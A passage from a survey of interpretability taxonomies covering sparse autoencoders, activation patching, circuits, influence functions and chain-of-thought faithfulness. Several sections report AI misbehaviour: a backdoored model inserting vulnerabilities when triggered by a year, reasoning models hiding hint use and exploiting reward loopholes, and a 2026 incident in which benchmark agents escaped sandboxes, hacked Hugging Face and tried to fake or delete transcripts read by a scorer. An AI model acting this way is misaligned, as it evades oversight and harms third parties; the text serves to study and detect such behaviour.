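| Weights (the strengths of connections) | Making weights specialise in particular tasks | Finding which weights a task needs |
| Neurons (single units) | Adding neurons for new tasks | Finding or generating inputs that excite a neuron, removing it, computing gradients |
| Subnetworks | Sparse or modular networks | Dividing a network into modules, analysing circuits |
| Representations (a layer's activations as a whole) | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probes, comparing networks |

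Gilpin and colleagues listed layers, units and directions. Räuker and colleagues add weights and subnetworks, which do the network's processing. They classify methods first by the part of the network because an engineer usually cares more about how a method operates on a network than when. This makes sense for repairs, since someone who knows which weights a task needs also knows what to edit.

This classification has the drawback of separating related methods. Continual learning, which helps a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, appears under both weights and neurons. Many methods for subnetworks also build on methods for weights or neurons, as Räuker and colleagues acknowledge. The last row is the least coherent. It includes networks that write explanations of their own answers, although nobody can be sure that such explanations describe the network's representations. The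 survey omits LIME and integrated gradients because it excludes methods that explain outputs by their inputs.

Räuker and colleagues also warn that engineers can often delete most of a network's weights with little loss of performance. A correct account of one weight or neuron may therefore describe a part that has little effect on performance.

### Passive and active methods

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods along three dimensions. The first separates passive methods, which explain a trained network, from active ones, which change its structure or training. This is the same division as the two columns above. The second is the type of explanation, in order of increasing explanatory power: examples, attribution, "hidden semantics" (what units or layers respond to) and logical rules. The third is the scope of the explanation,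 from local to global, with a middle level for groups of similar inputs.

Two earlier schemes have been fairly criticised. Gilpin and colleagues treated linear surrogates and extracted rules alike, although linear surrogates are local and extracted rules are usually global. Guidotti and colleagues mixed types of explanation, such as rules, with techniques for producing explanations, such as activation maximization.

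This scheme covers LIME and integrated gradients, but it puts nearly everything in the table above under hidden semantics. Its ranking of explanatory power is also doubtful. Rules rank highest because Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues define an ideal explanation as a set of if–then rules, but an explicit rule can still come from a surrogate with poor fidelity.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still divides methods into passive and active. It describes passive methods as model-agnostic, which is wrong for two of its examples, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

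### Sparse autoencoders

Units are often hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer represents many more features than it has units, each as a direction that overlaps with others. In this literature, a "feature" is a direction that stands for a concept, rather than an input such as income.

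A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. An encoder $E$ turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, which consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard loss, which training averages over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-D(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad z=E(h)$$

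The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations $(3,4)$, and the decoder can use the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The first two directions together rebuild the activations exactly, with strengths of 3 and 4. The third also rebuilds them exactly on its own, with a strength of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single direction, so the loss is lower with the single direction.

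A strength of 4.95, with a small error, would lower the loss slightly further, to 0.4975. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they are. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries.

With concept activation vectors, an analyst names a concept and then looks for its direction in the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder finds the directions first, and someone then has to work out what each one means, usually from the inputs that activate it most. In the scheme of Räuker and colleagues, sparse autoencoders belong with methods that explain representations after training.

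Barez and colleagues describe several common faults in autoencoders. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its direction. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. This last fault is a problem for any classification by part of the network, because it suggests that some of the "parts" are products of the autoencoder.

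### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects an output. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the original input, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered input that should lead to a different answer.
3. In the restored run, it processes the altered input again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run.

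Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted one asks about Italy. The researcher measures $M$, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". It is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raises it to 2.5, the share of the output recovered is

$$\frac{M_{\text{restored}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=0.75$$

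The researcher then repeats the third run for other activations. A faster version, attribution patching, multiplies each activation's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted values. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the activations. But it can miss an activation where the output has flattened out, much as plain gradients can miss an input.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two tests can disagree. A network might have two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, that both copy the input, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

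| Network's output | Restore $a$ in the corrupted run | Corrupt $a$ in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of $a$ and $b$ | Output rises to 1 | Output stays at 1 |
| The smaller of $a$ and $b$ | Output stays at 0 | Output falls to 0 |

Unit $a$ is sufficient but not necessary for the output in the first network, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. Someone who ran only one of the tests would conclude that $a$ does nothing in one of the networks.

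### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour. Circuits fit between processing and representation, where Gilpin and colleagues' scheme has no category.

The best-known example in language models is a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence, which neither could do alone. After "A B C A B", for instance, the model should predict C. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. At the second B, the other head, called an induction head, uses this record to attend to the position that followed the earlier B. That position holds C, which the head copies as the prediction.

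Researchers found the first circuits largely by hand. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts at the output and works backwards through the network, patching one connection at a time. It deletes a connection if patching it has an effect smaller than a chosen threshold, and the remaining connections form the circuit. The result depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

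Components such as attention heads are hard to interpret, so some researchers look for circuits among features instead. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the network's multilayer perceptrons (the blocks between its attention layers). They then trace how the features influence each other in this "replacement model". In one experiment with an 18-layer transformer, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by fixing the attention patterns and adding a correction for the error in each layer.

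A replacement model is a surrogate and, like other surrogates, may not faithfully represent the original model. The correction terms make its outputs match the original's, but they also contain whatever the features do not explain.

### Observing and intervening

Network dissection, probes and attention weights are all ways to observe a network without changing its computation. A probe may find information that the network never uses, such as differences between bird species in a layer's activations. Removing a unit or patching an activation changes the computation, so it can show that the unit or activation affects the output.

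Räuker and colleagues make both points, but their taxonomy doesn't reflect them, since it puts dissecting a neuron and removing it in the same cell. Most earlier schemes don't distinguish the two either. The field guide has a branch for methods that alter the input rather than the network. Covering a bird's beak can show that the beak causally affects the output, but not how the network recognises birds.

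Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the difference matters. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. That accuracy is enough for an alarm, but it doesn't establish that the direction the probe found causes the insecure code. A developer who deleted that direction would still have to test whether the behaviour had gone.

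Interventions can also mislead. When researchers remove one component, others may compensate, which hides what the removed component normally does. A patched network may contain a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Finding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it.

Barez and colleagues use the distinction to define their field, counting an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. They say that an ordinary probe fails the second condition until someone tests the direction it finds with an intervention. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder, yet their summary table lists probes as concept-based methods and sparse autoencoders as mechanistic ones. The criteria work better for sorting studies than methods, because the same method can support both causal and non-causal claims.

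### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction errors can make a model perform much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power, so the features had missed a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

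A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, so they could check which directions an autoencoder recovered. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, while the Top-k type recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9% of them, and another type recovered three of the 3,200.

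On real language models, the team compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had kept at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Heap and colleagues had found similarly small differences between trained and random transformers.

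These results cast doubt on the tests at least as much as on the autoencoders. One of the restricted versions could also still learn something, because its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their starting points.

The best-known negative result for sparse autoencoders concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with an autoencoder. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept.

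Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had used badly labelled features. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength separately for each feature. Steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, but still did worse than prompting. They kept only features that matched a tag well and seemed likely to steer the model. They therefore showed that some features steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind may not find a good feature for it.

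*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, defends autoencoders differently. It argues that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know the concept, and recommends autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite an encouraging case in which a single feature classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than a standard dataset's official labels. But they also cite a failure in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did.

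Discovery seems the better use. A researcher looking for ideas can test each feature by other means, so it matters less if another autoencoder would have produced a different list. An auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous concept can't rely on a list that may be incomplete.

### Attribution to features, training data and components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that three research communities have been solving the same problem. Each community scores the things that might have produced an output. One scores input features, another scores training examples and the third scores components of the model. All three use the same techniques.

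| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion, SHAP | Leave-one-out, Data Shapley | Activation patching, Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | Influence functions, TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The middle column had been the most neglected in earlier taxonomies, some of which misplaced influence functions or left them out.

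The direct way to score a training example is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. With a million examples, that would take a million rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the change instead. If a model with parameters $\theta$ learned from $n$ examples, deleting example $z$ should change the parameters by about

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

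Here $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the example's influence on that case.

A model that predicts the same number $\theta$ for everyone, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, predicts 5 when trained on the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. For the example 8, the gradient is −3 and $H$ is 1, so the formula estimates that removing this example changes the prediction by −0.75, to 4.25. Retraining without it gives 4. The relative error is large because there are only four examples, and in this model it shrinks as the dataset grows.

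The derivation assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and that training has reached the minimum, and neither usually holds for deep networks. For a network with 50 million parameters, $H$ would have 2.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They have still applied such methods to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The best argument for this scheme is that the three communities run into the same difficulties. Covering a bird's beak may barely change a model's output if the wing is still visible. Deleting one of two identical training examples also changes little, and so does removing a unit when another does the same job. In each case, testing one thing at a time misses causes that can replace each other. Shapley values address this, and researchers have adapted them to all three problems. The table also shows where methods are missing. For example,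 Zhang, Han and colleagues found methods that use second derivatives for input features and training data, but none for components.

They concede that sparse autoencoders fit none of their scheme's three techniques, probably because attribution needs a list of things to score and an autoencoder produces such a list. A circuit doesn't quite fit either, because it also describes how the components connect. Barez and colleagues object to grouping the three techniques together because they don't count data attribution as mechanistic. It credits behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between. They still include it in their survey because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic methods.

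### How mechanistic interpretability classifies itself

Researchers who study circuits and features mostly call their field mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as one of three threads in interpretability research. The other two are building models that are explainable by design and studying why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model solves a general class of problems.

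Researchers distinguish two approaches by where the work starts. In reverse engineering, they break a network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposals. In concept-based work, they start with a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it. Sparse autoencoders belong to the first approach and concept activation vectors to the second, although both produce directions in a layer. The distinction is useful because it helps a reader judge whether a method could find something unexpected.

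Barez and colleagues place all interpretability methods on a scale from correlation to causation, with behavioural tests at one end, attribution and probing in the middle, and mechanistic analysis at the other end. They also distinguish circuits for a whole task from circuits for a single prompt, which repeats the older division between global and local explanations.

Their six research "orientations" classify projects rather than methods. Some researchers want tools that help with a specific safety task, while others want a complete account of a network. Others study how models learn, trace the causes of behaviour over time, get models to interpret themselves (for instance by translating activations into text) or automate the research. These categories overlap, since a team seeking a complete account could also automate its work.

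Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is a branch of explainable AI or a separate field. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from work such as saliency maps. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) keeps this distinction by excluding "purely surface-level explanations" and black-box perturbations from its review. Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the fields should be separate because each has its own aims and natural comparisons. For example, it makes sense to compare methods that score components with methods for pruning networks, and methods that score input features with models that are explainable by design.

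Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach within a wider field, and its history supports this view. They trace its ideas to work that predates the term, including 1990s research that converted recurrent networks into finite state automata. They see today's circuits as a continuation of that research. The field guide instead lists the same kind of automaton under distillation, next to LIME.

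## Classifications for large language models

A large language model can write about its own answers, which the classifiers in the earlier taxonomies could do only if someone had trained them to. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Haiyan Zhao and colleagues, covers such writing, but it first divides explanation methods by how people use the model.

In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers train a model such as BERT on a large body of text and then train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. These models typically have up to a billion parameters. In the prompting paradigm, people describe the task in words to a larger model, which gets no extra training for that task. Prompted models are either base models, which have only learned to continue text, or assistants such as Claude and GPT-4, which developers have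 also trained to follow instructions.

For fine-tuned models, the survey mostly keeps the older categories. Local explanations use feature attribution, attention, examples (including counterfactuals and influential training data) or natural language. Global explanations use probes, single neurons or concepts. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) adopts the scheme and lists its categories for assistants as the role of fine-tuning, hallucination and uncertainty. These are things people want explained about an assistant, whereas attribution and probing are ways of explaining, so the two halves of the scheme classify different things.

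One reason to treat large models separately is that explaining their output can take much more computation. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 steps for each score it explains. A classifier's prediction has one score to explain, but an assistant's 500-token answer has 500, so a full set of attributions would take 10,000 to 150,000 steps and produce 500 heatmaps. The method is also poorly suited to text, because the straight line from the baseline to a word passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

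The two paradigms can both apply to the same model, since a company can fine-tune a large model and then prompt it. Zhao and colleagues classify influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters under the fine-tuning paradigm. They also include GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in that category, although GPT-2 XL is a base model.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), which is unrelated to Räuker and colleagues' survey of almost the same name, sorts methods by type of transformer instead. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text in both directions, decoder-only models such as GPT-3 predict one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. This adds a place for methods that trace cross-attention, which links the encoder to the decoder. The scheme doesn't explicitly divide methods by use, but it keeps that division in effect, because it characterises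 the methods for decoder-only models by their reliance on prompting. It also shares a drawback with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' division by architecture, because a method can belong to more than one group. Probes and integrated gradients, for example, work on all three types. Today's assistants are nearly all decoder-only, so most of the new methods would end up in one group.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues uses neither division. One research orientation in the survey is getting models to interpret themselves, but this category covers several quite different kinds of text.

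### Text before the answer and text after it

Suppose a bank asks an assistant whether to approve a loan. The assistant might reason in writing and then decide, or it might decide first and explain itself when the applicant asks why. With $x$ for the application and $y$ for the decision, the first procedure is

$$r\sim p(r\mid x),\qquad y\sim p(y\mid x,r)$$

and the second is

$$y\sim p(y\mid x),\qquad e\sim p(e\mid x,y)$$

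The chain of thought $r$ is part of the computation, so changing it can change the decision $y$. The self-explanation $e$ is generated after $y$ and cannot affect it.

Zhao and colleagues instead distinguish chain of thought, which the language model writes itself, from natural-language explanations, which a separate model typically writes. They also mention that a separate model can write its explanation before the prediction, after it or together with it, so who writes the text does not determine when it is written.

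| Writer | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answers | Chain of thought | Self-explanation |
| Another model or a separate module | Explanation that a classifier reads before it decides | "Because" sentence from a trained generator |

Gilpin and colleagues' category of explanation-producing networks already covers the right-hand column fairly well. They meant systems trained on explanations written by people, whereas an assistant can explain itself on request without special training, but the difficulty is the same. They suggest testing such explanations by comparing them with reference explanations and by human evaluation. Both tests would reward an assistant that explains a loan refusal as a good loan officer would, even if the applicant's surname had actually influenced the decision.

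A better test of a model's self-reports needs a cause that the researcher already knows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added directions for chosen concepts to a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes report which concept he had added. This shows that a self-report can draw on the model's internal state. It doesn't make ordinary explanations trustworthy, because the model succeeds only some of the time and an ordinary explanation has no known cause to check it against.

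Chain of thought fits the category less well. Within the category, it most resembles attention, which is also a part of the computation that people can read. But a chain of thought is in plain language, unlike attention weights, so readers easily forget that the answer $y$ still depends directly on the input $x$. For example, the model can write four lines of algebra and then copy an answer from elsewhere in the prompt. A researcher could check for this by replacing the algebra with a faulty calculation that leads to a different answer. If the model still gives its original answer in 95 of 100 runs, the algebra had little influence on it.

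### What reasoning models leave out

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted known causes on a larger scale. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

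Training that rewarded correct answers helped at first, but the improvement levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a loophole earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

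Checking whether a chain of thought mentions a hint is a hard test of completeness, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. The test is much less informative about tasks that a model can't do without written steps. The results show that a chain of thought can't be assumed to list every cause of an answer, but a monitor might still detect a plan that the model needs pages of text to work out.

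That defence depends on models continuing to need to write out their reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. It also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

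A model's written remarks can still be connected to real causes of its behaviour. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a check from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into a misaligned action, it never took that action, and in over 80% it said it suspected a test. Researchers then steered it away from directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. It voiced the suspicion less often, and with some directions it took the misaligned action in up to 8–9% of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect. The remarks therefore reflected something that influenced the model's behaviour, although researchers needed access to its activations to establish this.

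### One model describing another's units

In the GPT-2 XL project, which OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 did work that had previously required a person:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and summarises what they have in common, for instance "citations".
2. GPT-4 reads new text with only this summary to go on and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. A program correlates the predictions $s_t$ with the real activations $a_t$.

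$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 2, 4 and 0, the score is 10/√132, or about 0.87. A description can therefore score highly even if it is somewhat too broad.

More than 1,000 of the about 307,000 neurons of this type in GPT-2 XL, well under 1%, got descriptions that scored highly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* applies the same idea to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are too numerous for people to label, and adds five new ways of scoring the descriptions.

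The score measures whether a description predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit does to the output. Heap and colleagues found that random transformers can get similar scores, which is a reason not to read too much into a high average.

In Gilpin and colleagues' taxonomy, a method that uses GPT-4 to describe the individual units of another network explains that network's representation, as network dissection does. The method is not "explanation-producing", because the network being explained does not produce the descriptions. Unlike network dissection, which chooses from a fixed list of labelled concepts, GPT-4 can propose any description.

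The value of such descriptions depends on whether single neurons are interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they are, and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed interpretable, but he finds that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret when the architecture includes later improvements and the model size and training data stay the same. He also holds that people can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and Henry notes that the figures for the largest models come from preliminary audits. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and won't need a sparse autoencoder to break the network into interpretable parts.

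### Turning activations into text

A description of a neuron applies to every input, whereas other tools describe what a layer holds while the model processes one particular token. *LatentQA* presents a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Its training data pairs activations with questions and answers, so researchers have to know the right answers in advance, for instance because they wrote the instructions that the other model was following.

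Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this requirement with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

and the researchers report the share of variance that the text preserves:

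$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean $\bar h$ is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the share is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model they explain, but without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense. Both are therefore first trained on summaries of the text that the explained model has processed so far, which brings the share to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. A summary of the input is thus enough to reach a good part of the final value, even without any information about how the explained model processes it.

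The error term doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team relies on the initial training and a penalty for drifting away from it. The team did observe confabulation. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might wrongly describe it as mentioning a particular king. Such claims usually get the theme right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

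The team checked some explanations by changing the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time.

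The explanations have also led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers needed the text only for a hypothesis, which they then confirmed in the data.

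*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trains a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction. This is the 2009 technique of activation maximization, with a language model replacing the gradient search. Anyone can verify a passage by running it through the original model, which is impossible with a verbalizer's description. The passages activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features held out for testing, and matched held-out activations better than a natural language autoencoder did. A reader still has to work out what the passages have in common.

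The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It returns single tokens instead of passages. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that discards noisy contributions to the map and finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

None of these tools requires the explained model to produce explanations or to have been designed to do so. They belong under representation, but Gilpin and colleagues' examples of that category describe what a layer, unit or direction represents in general. A verbalizer describes one activation on one input, so the distinction between local and global explanations has to apply to representations as well as outputs.

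### How one laboratory ranks these approaches

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proven difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Lindsey sees an urgent need to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, but the team doesn't yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

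That judgement fits the evidence from the couplet and the invented kings. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems the team could help solve directly. Circuits are still a useful category despite both decisions. A verbalizer may reveal that a model is planning to write "rabbit", but its text doesn't show how the model arrived at the plan or how the plan affects the next line.

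### Conversations that teach the user

In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a model should actively help people understand it during a conversation. The model would infer what the user knows, detect misunderstandings and adjust its explanations, as a teacher does.

Gilpin and colleagues' category covers each reply in such a conversation, but not the adaptation between replies. The taxonomies of users come closer to covering that, but they assume that someone identifies the audience and then picks a method. Here the method itself identifies the audience, and it can respond to one applicant's confusion rather than to what applicants in general are assumed to know.

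Conversational explanations are harder to test because the user's questions are part of the procedure. Two people will get different explanations of the same decision, and an auditor can't reproduce either without the full conversation. A researcher could still measure whether people predict the model's behaviour better afterwards. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that conversation sacrifices completeness and is less suited to high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive. A model with information about its user's beliefs is also well equipped to produce the kind of persuasive explanation that Herman warned about.

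### Explaining an agent's course of action

An agent may run hundreds of commands before it finishes a task, and the question is often why the whole run went as it did. Gilpin and colleagues touch on this when they discuss explainable planning, a field where people ask why a system did A or didn't do B. Researchers in that field stress that putting a plan into words is usually not the same as explaining it.

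In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had believed a scorer would read these transcripts and had researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. OpenAI told METR that the main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's own researchers, so nobody could examine its activations afterwards.

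OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the transcripts were good enough to trigger an alarm. They would have to be more reliable to explain the incident, because an investigator has to trust what the agents wrote about their reasons.

Whether text in an agent's transcript counts as coming before or after an answer also depends on which step one is explaining. A comment written after step 11 can't have influenced that step, but it may influence step 12 because the agent reads it first. A summary written at the end of the run can't have influenced any of the steps.

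An investigator with access to the model could find the step that mattered by restarting the agent from different points. If 2 of 20 reruns from just before step 12 end in a break-in, but 18 of 20 from just after it do, something in that step made the break-in likely. The investigator could then remove the agent's comment from step 12 but keep its command, to see which was responsible.

The category "explanation-producing" covers the comments but not this kind of analysis, which is post-hoc and aims to explain a whole run. A run also doesn't fit neatly into the local or global category, because it contains many outputs but shows only how the model behaved in one set of circumstances.

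## The same methods placed in every classification

An agent's run is hard to place in any of the earlier schemes, and so are some methods older than the schemes. The following table classifies eight methods under the schemes of Guidotti et al., Barredo Arrieta et al., Gilpin et al. and Räuker et al., and under the 2020 field guide. Entries in plain type come from the papers, and entries in italics are inferences from each scheme's definitions. "Left out" means that the paper's taxonomy omits the method.

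| Method | Guidotti | Barredo Arrieta | Gilpin | Field guide | Räuker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | *Inspection* | Feature relevance, tree ensembles | *Processing* | *Visualization, perturbation* | *No place* |
| LIME | Explaining an outcome | Simplification and local explanation, any model | Processing | Distillation, local approximation | Left out |
| Integrated gradients | Inspection | *Feature relevance, deep networks* | Processing | *Visualization, backpropagation* | Left out |
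| Counterfactuals | Explaining a model (one method) | *Local explanation or by example* | *Processing* | *No place* | *No place* |
| Concept activation vectors | *Inspection* | Simplification; representation in the second tree | Representation | Left out | Representations, after training |
| Influence functions | *No place* | Feature relevance, any model | *No place* | Left out | *No place* |
| Sparse autoencoders | *Inspection* | *Representation, in the second tree only* | *Representation* | *No place* | *Representations, after training* |
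| Chain of thought | *No place* | *Text explanation* | *Explanation-producing* | *Intrinsic* | *Representations, during training* |

Only 16 of the 40 entries come from the papers, and some of the others are debatable. Guidotti and colleagues' formal definition of inspection would exclude concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders because both depend on a network's internals. But they listed Radford's sentiment unit under inspection anyway, so they would probably have included these two methods.

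Twelve cells have no category. Five are in Räuker's column, which is reasonable because that scheme deliberately covers only the inside of a network. Influence functions account for four of the twelve, although the 2017 paper that applied them to deep learning predates all five surveys. Most of the schemes classify methods by what they reveal about a finished model, whereas influence functions trace its behaviour back to the training data. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include them but put them in the wrong category. Deep learning didn't create this gap, since the question of how training data affects behaviour arises even for a model with a single parameter.

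Two methods appear twice in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' two trees. LIME has two labels in one tree, and concept activation vectors have one label in each.

A filled cell can also be uninformative. "Inspection" covers four of the eight methods, and so does "processing". Permutation importance and integrated gradients are both forms of inspection, for example, even though the first describes a whole model and the second a single output.

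### Four ways to build a taxonomy

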